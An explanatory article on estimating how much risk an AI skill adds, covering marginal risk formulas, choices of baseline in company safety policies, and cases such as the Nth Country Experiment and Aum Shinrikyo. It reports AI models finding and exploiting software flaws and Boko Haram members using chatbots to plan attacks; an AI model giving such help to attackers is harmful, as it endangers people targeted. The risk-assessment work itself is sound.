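# How Much Risk an AI Skill Adds: Baselines, Substitutes and Counterfactual Availability

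## What it means for an AI skill to add risk

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model, or one of its skills, adds to a world that already contains other ways of doing harm. AI companies use the idea to decide how strongly to protect a new model, and researchers use it when they argue about whether a model is safe to publish. The skill of finding flaws in software illustrates the idea well, because people were using machines to do it long before modern AI.

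Large programs contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes let an outsider read private data or take over a computer. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and every major web browser. The risk the model adds, called its marginal risk, depends on what an attacker can do with it that the same attacker could not do before. The number of flaws doesn't measure this, because programs that hunt for flaws automatically have existed for decades, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, and skilled attackers already used them.

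The early evidence on that is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public record in June 2026 and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, meaning to turn them into working attacks, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. One later case does suggest a gain in finding them. The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for taking programs apart, had checked its million-odd lines of code with conventional tools for years, and early in 2026 had also fixed everything an OpenAI product found. Anthropic's scanner then produced 372 more reports. In *Myths in R2Land*, the maintainer, pancake (2026), reports no false alarms among them and partly credits the software around the model, which builds the program, runs it and checks each finding. This is a single project that one person runs as a hobby, so the gain on a well-staffed codebase may be smaller.

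Some of the gain may be that more people can do the work. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that earlier models needed longer and more complicated instructions to find as much. Finding a flaw also does not necessarily lead to harm. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reported in July on research that found attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws.

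### The terms

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. The baseline is the situation without the skill or model. It can be human performance, the technology of an earlier year, a company's previous model or a competitor's model, and the choice can greatly change the marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the same definition and notes that AI developers apply it inconsistently, each using its own baseline.

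*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses "marginal risk" to mean the threats that advanced AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack, rather than a quantity. A list of such threats is useful, but it doesn't show how much risk AI adds. Here, marginal risk always means that added amount.

Marginal risk is easy to confuse with uplift and counterfactual availability. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance at a task caused by access to an AI model, and researchers can measure it in a trial. Marginal risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how much damage they can do. Counterfactual availability is how easily people could get the same ability from another source if the model did not exist. When it is high, uplift over that other source is small, and marginal risk usually is too.

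Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities or stealing its weights, the parameters it learned in training. They can do little for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The developer cannot see what users do with the model or recall copies they have downloaded.

### A skill, a model and a release

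Arguments about added risk often go wrong because people are judging different things. One person may be judging a skill, asking how much more dangerous the world is if AI can find software flaws than if it can't. Another may be asking how much danger one model with that skill adds when other models also have it. A company's safety team usually has to judge a decision, such as whether to offer the model to the public, to a short list of partners or to nobody.

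The three answers can differ widely. Suppose that five models find flaws equally well and are equally easy to reach. The skill may add a great deal of risk compared with a world in which no AI had it, while any one of the five models adds little, because an attacker who lost access to it would turn to the other four.

How a model is released can affect risk as much as the model itself. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. If the company had published the weights instead, any attacker could have used the same model with the same skill. For this reason *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuous monitoring of AI risk, treats risk as expected harm that changes with the conditions of deployment, not as a fixed property of the model. A test score that shows what a model can do is evidence about a source of risk, but estimating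 harm from it takes several more steps.

### The formula

Risk analysts in other industries have long broken expected harm into parts, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, carry the practice over to AI. In its simplest form:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Write A for attempts, p for the chance of success and H for the harm per success, with a 0 for the baseline and a 1 for the world with the AI skill. Marginal risk is then the difference between two products:

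marginal risk = (A₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (A₀ × p₀ × H₀)

In an invented case, attackers make 100 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. If an AI skill raises the success rate to 1.4%, expected harm rises to $1.4 million. The skill's marginal risk is the difference, $400,000 or 0.4 extra successful attacks a year. Attributing the whole $1.4 million to the skill would overstate the harm it adds by a factor of 3.5.

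An AI skill may change more than the success rate of attacks. Easier attacks may attract more attackers or let the same ones try more often, and a better tool may let them target richer or better-defended victims. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 1% | $1 million | $1 million | – |
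| Higher success rate | 100 | 1.4% | $1 million | $1.4 million | $0.4 million |
| More attempts as well | 150 | 1.4% | $1 million | $2.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Larger targets as well | 150 | 1.4% | $2 million | $4.2 million | $3.2 million |

Because the factors multiply, their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Alone, the three changes would add $0.4 million, $0.5 million and $1 million, for a total of $1.9 million, but together they add $3.2 million. A study that measures only the success rate, which is what most experiments can measure, would find the smallest of the three effects and miss how the other two magnify it.

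The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and all of them must work. Suppose an attacker finds a usable flaw 50% of the time and, having found one, completes the rest of the attack 2% of the time. The baseline success rate is then 1%. If AI raises the chance of finding a flaw to 70%, the overall rate rises to 1.4%. Even a tool that always found a flaw would raise it only to 2% unless it also helped with the later steps.

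Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, filled in such a formula for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Their baseline was a world with little or no use of AI, and they asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of autumn 2025. Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. All four factors contributed to the increases.

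In the other two scenarios, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell below the baseline. The stated reason was that the AI tools of the time would slow such attackers down or mislead them. Marginal risk can in principle be negative, but part of this result seems to come from the method. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the rest, and they did not always reproduce the wide uncertainty in the baseline figures they were given. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the models they assessed are more than a year old. The structure remains useful because analysts using it must state which factor a skill is supposed to change.

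### Why differences are easier to estimate than totals

Nobody knows how many people try to break into computers each year, and there are hardly any records of rarer and worse events, such as attacks with biological weapons. Williams and colleagues say absolute risk is so hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and there is little data. Comparing the risk with and without an AI skill can require much less of this knowledge.

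Suppose that in the invented case the number of attempts is unknown and could be anything from 10 to 1,000 a year. The number of successful attacks with AI is then between 0.14 and 14 a year, a range so wide that it is close to useless. But the ratio of successful attacks with the skill to successful attacks without it is always 1.4, because the number of attempts is a factor in both and cancels. An experimenter can estimate that ratio by giving a task to two groups of people, one with the model and one without, and doesn't need to know anything about the world's attackers.

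The cancelling has limits. It works only for factors that the skill leaves alone, and if AI draws in new attackers, their number no longer cancels. In the study of nine cyberattacks, this was where the human experts disagreed most. Their estimates of probabilities were fairly close together, while their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied far more. (A probability cannot exceed 1, which may account for part of the contrast.)

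*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends using marginal risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, says the increase must be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Converting a ratio into a number of deaths or dollars requires the size of the baseline. In the example, the extra successes range from 0.04 to 4 a year. We can therefore be much more confident about whether a skill makes things worse, and by what proportion, than about the absolute increase. Where AI creates a danger with no earlier counterpart, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero and the marginal risk equals the total risk.

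The same practical reasoning appears outside the study of misuse. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often no one knows how accurate either is, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known. *MARIA* therefore proposes comparing the two directly.

European transport regulation contains a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. France introduced a version of it, worded "globally at least equivalent", for urban guided transport such as metros and trams in a decree of May 2003, according to a guide from the French transport safety agency STRMTG. A 2017 decree kept the requirement, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent*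 (2025) explains how to demonstrate compliance for automated road vehicles that carry passengers. The builder of a new line has to show that it is no worse than what passengers already accept, without having to settle how many deaths society should tolerate.

The parallel with AI is imperfect. A new metro system usually replaces another way of travelling, and the rule requires a marginal risk of zero or less. A new AI model mostly adds to the tools attackers already have rather than replacing them, so its marginal risk is rarely below zero. Someone therefore has to decide what increase is acceptable, because the comparison doesn't determine that.

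### How the idea entered the debate on AI

In February 2019 OpenAI began releasing GPT-2, a text generator, in stages. It held back the largest versions at first because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied that holding them back was pointless. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version and published it to show that a malicious actor could easily have done the same.

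Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined that kind of reply. They used the term "counterfactual possession" for the possibility that a would-be attacker may acquire the relevant knowledge even if the researchers do not publish it. The more likely this is, the less harm publication does. An attacker might make the discovery independently, get it from other attackers, or learn it from another research group that publishes the same thing soon afterwards.

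They accepted the first two of these routes as reasons to worry less, but rejected the last. They argued that researchers deciding whether to publish risky work should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and should not excuse publication because someone else will publish anyway or because earlier literature already contains most of it. If every group reasons from what the others will do, each can conclude that its own contribution is harmless.

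Shevlane and Dafoe also asked which attackers gain. They argued that the largest gains go to people with enough skill to use a research paper but not enough to have written it. They call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it shifts with what researchers release. Ready-made code helps less able attackers, trained weights help those who could not pay for the training, and a new scientific insight helps strong teams that had not quite reached it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned against dismissing a risk just because state agencies need no help. Many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

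The same test applies to defenders, who might have learned of a danger without the publication. In computer security this often favours openness, because programmers who learn of a flaw can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user. Many misuses of AI instead exploit human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which no one can fix by sending out an update. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does less for security in AI than in software.

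By late 2023 the argument had moved from research papers to open-weight models. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called marginal risk "the critical question" and judged the evidence for it quite limited. A few months later, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing it. The analyst (1) identifies the threat and the people behind it, (2) describes the risk that exists without open models, (3) describes the defences that exist without them, (4) presents evidence that open models add to the risk, (5) assesses how easily defences could adapt, and (6) states the uncertainties and assumptions.

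Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the automated detection of software flaws. The threat came from hackers ranging from individuals to states. The existing risk was already high, because attackers had long had free tools for finding flaws and need only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all. Existing defences included layered security and rewards for people who report flaws. On the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating flaw detection with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. They concluded that the marginal risk was low.

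For fake intimate images of real people, by contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable and good defences hard to find. The models let non-experts make such images of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or phone, any built-in restrictions were easily removed, and there were documented victims. People had made these images with Photoshop for years, but that did not bring the added risk close to zero, because Photoshop took time and skill that most abusers lacked.

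Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to grade earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues said this did not necessarily make the studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. In a later account of the work, Stanford HAI cited an MIT study as a cautionary tale because it assessed the dangers of open models without comparing them with closed models or a web search. A lack of evidence for an increase does not prove there was none, so in 2024 neither side of the dispute had proved its case.

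The verdict on flaw-finding dates from early 2024 and rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The tools have since changed greatly, but it is less clear whether the balance has. In July 2026 a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck told Poireault that AI was, for now, helping people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

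Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the six steps as a complete guide to release decisions. The steps provide no way to weigh the risk against the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of not releasing, and they cannot deal with dangers that no one has yet thought of. They also depart from Shevlane and Dafoe on a point that people have disagreed about ever since. Shevlane and Dafoe held that the existence of similar published work did not justify publishing more, whereas Kapoor and colleagues measured a new release against existing technology, including closed AI models.

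## Choosing what to compare the skill with

Kapoor and colleagues differed from Shevlane and Dafoe on what to compare a release with, and that choice can determine the conclusion before anyone runs a test. Researchers and AI companies use at least seven comparisons, and Williams and colleagues note that the right one may depend on context and purpose.

### Seven baselines

The simplest baseline is an unaided novice, someone with no training in the task, no AI and no other help. If novices succeed only when they have the model, the model can make up for a lack of skill. But most real attackers can search the web, download free tools or ask on a forum, so this comparison tends to overstate the added risk.

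Comparing a model with a human expert gives a scale that people already understand. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the levels of ability at which AI companies promise stronger protection. One of Meta's levels involved finding software flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Such a comparison shows how able the model is, but not who gains from it. It also requires good data on people, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that the human scores in use are not yet good enough for meaningful comparisons with AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), many thresholds also don't specify whether the expert has AI. This matters because an expert with AI is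 harder to beat than one without.

Studies of weapons and cyberattacks typically compare a model with what people can find through an internet search, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. This comparison shows whether the model adds anything to public information, but not whether it adds anything to other models. It is also hard to ensure that people in the group without AI don't use a chatbot.

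Where specialised software such as radare2 did the work before modern AI, it is the natural comparison. This comparison can show a gain over the older tools, but only for people who know how to use them. Beginners who could use a model in an afternoon can't substitute a program that takes a year to learn.

A developer's previous model is the most convenient baseline, since the company has both models and can give them the same tests. The UK's AI Safety Institute made this comparison in 2024 for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison shows what the upgrade changed, but a small improvement is not reassuring if the earlier model was already dangerous. The word "uplift" adds to the confusion because, according to *Principles and Guidelines*, OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model, whereas most researchers use it for a change in what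 people can do.

Comparing a new model with a rival's shows what attackers would lose if the new model weren't released and they had to use the rival's instead. To make this comparison, the developer needs to know what the rival's model can do, how well its safeguards work and whether it will remain available. The comparison doesn't show how much danger the two models create together.

The last baseline is the world at a fixed past date, often 2023. Using the same date each time lets people compare results from different years and see how much has changed. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI, or how much the latest model contributed. A 2023 baseline also already includes some AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

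### One score, three verdicts

Suppose novices using a new model find a usable flaw in 60 of 100 test programs. Suppose also that novices make 1,000 attempts a year on similar programs, and that those who find a flaw complete the rest of the attack 2% of the time. With the model, they succeed 12 times a year (1,000 × 60% × 2%). The table compares this with three invented baselines, keeping the number of attempts the same.

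| What the novices would use otherwise | Flaws found in 100 programs | Successful attacks a year | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine and free software from 2023 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 55 | 11 | 1 |
| A rival's public model | 60 | 12 | 0 |

The added risk is large in the first row, small in the second and zero in the third, even though the model and its score are the same in all three. All three results are correct, so a company could report only the last row, or a critic only the first, without saying anything false.

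The order of release also matters. If the new model had come out before its rival, its developer would have had to report one extra attack a year, and the rival's developer could have reported none. The open-weight model raised the number of attacks from 2 to 11, the first of the two equal models raised it to 12, and the second left it unchanged. Together, the three models account for the ten extra attacks in the first row.

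### Whether the attacker can reach an expert

In the same example, an expert without AI finds flaws in 80 of the 100 programs. Novices with the model find far fewer, but they still succeed six times as often as novices with the tools of 2023. Anyone who took "worse than an expert" to mean "no added risk" would miss ten attacks a year. Conversely, a model that scored 90 would be better than the expert, but an intelligence agency that already employs hundreds of such experts might gain little from it except time.

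We can judge marginal risk from a comparison with an expert only if we know whether the attacker could have had an expert's help. Some criminals can hire one. Many other people don't know whom to ask or can't pay, and an expert they approach may refuse, cheat them or go to the police. A model that is no better than an expert can therefore add a lot of risk when one attacker uses it and almost none when another does.

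Some companies include cost in their thresholds. In the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected, Meta also asked whether a model could do the work quickly, or for much less than such services cost on the black market. Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. These measure added risk better than a comparison of skill alone, because they take account of what the attacker would otherwise have to pay. But Magic's figure applies to someone who is already an expert, and a model might save that person little while making the same attack possible for a beginner. Jackson and colleagues complain that company thresholds often don't make clear whether they refer to helping experts or beginners.

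To leave a margin of safety, Raman and colleagues recommend setting limits well below expert level, perhaps halfway to it, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" suggests another reason for lower limits, since the people who gain most may have only part of an expert's skill.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The first row of the table uses a pre-AI baseline, and the third uses a post-AI one. The second row would also be post-AI if the rival's model did not exist. A human expert can be either type of baseline, depending on whether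 the expert uses AI.

Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which type of baseline they use. Under Amazon's policy, for example, the test is whether a model offers a material improvement over "other publicly available research or existing tools", and Williams and colleagues could conclude only that this might include other companies' models. The test is much stricter if those models are excluded, because including them makes the baseline post-AI and raises it with every release.

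The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents a similar choice. The Forum is an industry group whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper contrasts static historical standards, which a developer sets once and never adjusts, with marginal risk assessments, which count only what a model adds to what is already possible. Alaga and Chen use "marginal risk" more broadly, to include a comparison with 2023.

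In June 2025 the members used different baselines. Anthropic first assessed a model's dangers against a fixed 2023 baseline, before considering safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, those that people could not already achieve with existing resources, including other advanced models. Anthropic's policy also let it reconsider its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, so a single company could use one baseline to assess danger and another to decide on safeguards.

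A good argument for the post-AI baseline is that a company deciding whether to release a model controls only the risk its own release adds. If an equally able model is already public and just as easy to misuse, withholding the new one deprives honest users of it and protects hardly anyone. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, soon stops helping with this decision. Once ordinary models far exceed that baseline, every new model fails the comparison, whether it adds a lot to the present danger or nothing.

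The Forum adds that a fixed standard could put the developers who keep to it at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If programmers have since fixed the flaws that attackers relied on in 2023, a comparison with that year mixes the effects of AI and of the fixes. A better pre-AI baseline would be today's world without the AI, which analysts have to estimate because nobody can observe it.

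The argument for a pre-AI baseline is that someone needs to track the total increase in risk. In the invented example, the developer of the second of two equally capable models correctly reports that it adds no risk, although there are six times as many successful attacks as before. A hospital deciding how much to spend on computer security needs to know about that sixfold rise. A post-AI baseline resets to the current level of risk at each release, and the Forum itself warns that small increases can compound into "risk creep".

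Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a model with others can help judge a particular release, but object to relying on that comparison alone. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. Suppose the rival in the example offers its model only online, and the new developer publishes its weights because the estimated added risk is zero. If the rival later withdraws its model after an incident, the published one stays in circulation and now accounts for one extra attack a year, so the estimate of zero no longer holds.

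*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects marginal risk altogether as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares such systems to a laboratory doing risky research on viruses, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. This example only weakly supports rejecting the concept, because a marginal assessment would count nearly all of the laboratory's risk. Even if ten other laboratories were equally careless, this one would still add about 0.9 percentage points a month to the chance of a pandemic. Other sources of danger reduce a model's marginal risk when an attacker can switch between them, but they do little to reduce the risk of independent accidents.

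Many older industries don't have to choose a comparison, because they judge each system against a limit agreed in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable limit.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline would take one sentence in a policy document. Preparing to reduce the total risk is much harder, because no company controls that total and someone would have to decide beforehand what level is unacceptable. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as those of the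 industry at the time and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare. This might stop a company from falling behind the industry, but it would not help if the industry's standards were also careless.

Estimating the pre-AI risk also takes work. Murray and colleagues, whose formula for expected harm appeared earlier, base their estimate on historical rates, incident reports and past cases, then ask experts to check it. To test this check, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging for cyberattacks, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of records. Experts have much less to check an estimate against when an attack has hardly ever happened.

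### What a checkable claim must state

Jackson and colleagues found that company thresholds often depend on words without clear definitions, such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant". When a company says its model offers "no meaningful uplift over existing tools", nobody can test the claim, because readers don't know who would be using the model, for what task, or which tools the company had in mind.

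*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting a trial's result. A researcher should be able to state who took part and what their task was, what access to AI they had, what the comparison was, how large the effect was and how uncertain, what period the study covered, and how far the result applies. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond the evidence. The template is meant for measured effects on people, so a claim about risk also needs estimates of how many people would try to cause harm and how much harm they would do.

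The actor and the task need the most detail, because a finding about amateurs who send fraudulent emails to small firms may not hold for a state agency that wants to break into a power grid. Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by the attacker, the target and the type of attack. The lists they drew on for cyberattacks would give 560 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and modelled a small selection of the rest.

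A claim about how much risk a skill adds needs a date, because a new substitute can make it false within months. It should name the substitutes and state how much money, time and skill each one requires, and how likely an attacker is to get caught using it. A substitute that costs a year's wages does not much reduce the added risk from an attacker who can't afford it.

For the invented model, a checkable claim about uplift might read: "In November 2026, people with a year of programming experience but no training in security had one day to find a usable flaw in each of 100 test programs. They succeeded on 60 with our model and on 55 with the best open-weight model, which cost them $15 per program to run. With a search engine and free software from 2023, they succeeded on 10." Readers can see the effect of this release from the post-AI comparison and the change since 2023 from the pre-AI one.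 Another team could repeat the test, and a critic who knew of a cheaper or better substitute could name it.

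## Why public information is not the same as usable ability

Sceptics of AI risk first pointed to the internet as a substitute for AI. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls the 2023 debate over whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon, when sceptics said that all the necessary information was on Google. He disagrees, but the sceptics had official support in the United States for a time. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in late 2024 that AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information.

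Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The information needed to do the harm is public.
2. The attacker can find it.
3. The attacker can tell the correct version from the wrong ones.
4. The attacker can assemble the parts into a plan that fits the situation.
5. The attacker can carry out the plan.

Therefore, the argument concludes, an AI model that offers the same information adds nothing.

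"It's already on the internet" covers only the first premise. Suppose it is true, and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of the other four steps. The overall chance of success is about 6%. If AI raises the chance at steps 2, 3 and 4 to 90% and doesn't help with step 5, the overall chance rises to 36%, even though the AI reveals no secret information. If only one attacker in a thousand could manage step 5, AI would still multiply the chance of success by nearly six, but only from about 0.01% to 0.07%. Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a model that makes the work easier may lead more people to try.

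### Finding, checking and fitting the answer

Amodei says the first premise was never true of biological weapons. Genomes are freely available, but some key steps and much of the practical know-how are not. Outsiders can hardly check this, because a list of the missing steps would itself be dangerous. For lesser harms, such as writing a fraudulent email, the premise is usually true.

At the second step, a model mainly saves time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), novices can find and understand information about biological and chemical weapons that is already online faster with AI than with internet searches alone. The gain is probably largest for people who don't know what to search for, because search engines work best with the right term and a chatbot can often work out that term from a clumsy description.

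An answer is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it is right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices doing biology on a computer, reports that plausible but wrong answers from a model often held them back more than refusals did, perhaps because a refusal at least prompts people to look elsewhere. A reliable model can make it much easier to tell what is right by comparing conflicting versions and explaining mistakes. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

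Juelich's study also shows how a model can fit an answer to the user's situation. Arise TV's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the group asked AI tools for ideas after a defensive trench frustrated an assault on a military base. No manual describes that particular trench, but a user can describe it to a chatbot and ask again if the first suggestion fails. In 57 interviews with Juelich, 27 former members recalled using AI before, during and after attacks. But according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks.

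Models, too, can have information without being able to apply it. In specialised work, they are less good at deciding what to do next than at interpreting earlier results. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but the best of them met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they had failed to use.

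AI also lowers language barriers. A former Boko Haram member quoted by ADF Magazine said that users could ask a question aloud and get a detailed answer, which would help people who read poorly. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) points out that coverage of many African languages is still unreliable. Even grammatical text may fail to persuade people in a particular culture. These problems seriously limit propaganda but matter less for instructions, which the reader only has to understand. Attackers can also often switch to a widely spoken language or ask a local helper.

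### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began an experiment that tested the first four premises. It asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expressions could give them hints.

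They finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A veteran weapons designer later told them that a bomb built to their design would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which published declassified records of the experiment, says that access to nuclear material, rather than design information, remains the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to an estimate in the records, the plants needed to make the material would have cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would have needed a staff of several hundred.

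The experiment supports the claim that public sources can be enough for a design, even on a subject that governments guard closely, but it doesn't show that just anyone could produce one from them. The three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the weapons designer doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same.

When the US Department of Energy reviewed the records for release, it withheld the titles of the public works the physicists had consulted. Anyone could read those works, but a list of them would spare another team much of the searching and sorting. An AI model that points its user to the right sources could save the same work.

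A good AI model might shorten such a project from three person-years to weeks, or let weaker physicists succeed. The experiment can't show whether it would, because it included no novices and no second group with better tools. A faster design also would not have produced any nuclear material.

### Tacit knowledge and Aum Shinrikyo

The fifth premise, that the attacker can carry out the plan, often depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and by working beside those who already have it, and which they can't fully put into writing. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) gives a harmless example. Laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce measurements of sapphire quality that physicists in Moscow had reported. Both sides were specialists, but the dispute lasted through the 1980s and 1990s and bred mistrust.

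Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that it had recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Its nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, by Bergen's count, far fewer than one would expect from a group that wanted to bring on the apocalypse.

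*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and letters from former leaders of the cult to find out why it had more trouble making biological weapons than chemical ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the project, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can follow a recipe. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the cult's leading biologist had specialised in viruses and knew little about bacteria. The case supports the view that money, degrees and access to scientific literature are not enough, and suggests that they fall further short in biology than in chemistry.

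Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed for several reasons, and Bleek argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that any one of them would probably have been enough. The case therefore doesn't show which obstacle mattered most. Help with a single problem might not have changed the outcome, though an adviser able to help at every stage might have made a large difference. A chatbot would not have fixed the cult's organisational problems, however. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the founder, and they shelved the weapons programmes several times because they feared the police. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task and warns against generalising from such an odd group, so the case is weak evidence about what a more careful group could do, with or without AI.

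### A library or a tutor

People have drawn opposite conclusions from tacit knowledge, one of which is that information matters little. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, which reading the entire internet can't replace. If so, a novice at the bench would learn little from a chatbot trained on text.

The other conclusion is that a model may offer help that a library can't. Novices who fail at a complicated procedure often need someone to ask about what went wrong more than they need another text. Amodei expects models to give this kind of help, as technical support staff do, but over weeks or months. Revill and Jefferson argue more generally that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

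A lot depends on how much of this knowledge an expert could put into words if asked at the right moment. Experienced technicians can't write down everything that might go wrong, but they can often look at a failed experiment and suggest why it failed. A model that sees the experiment through a camera might do the same, though no model can give its user steady hands. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI meaningfully lowers the barrier posed by tacit knowledge or only makes the explicit part of the work easier, and the evidence so far is mixed.

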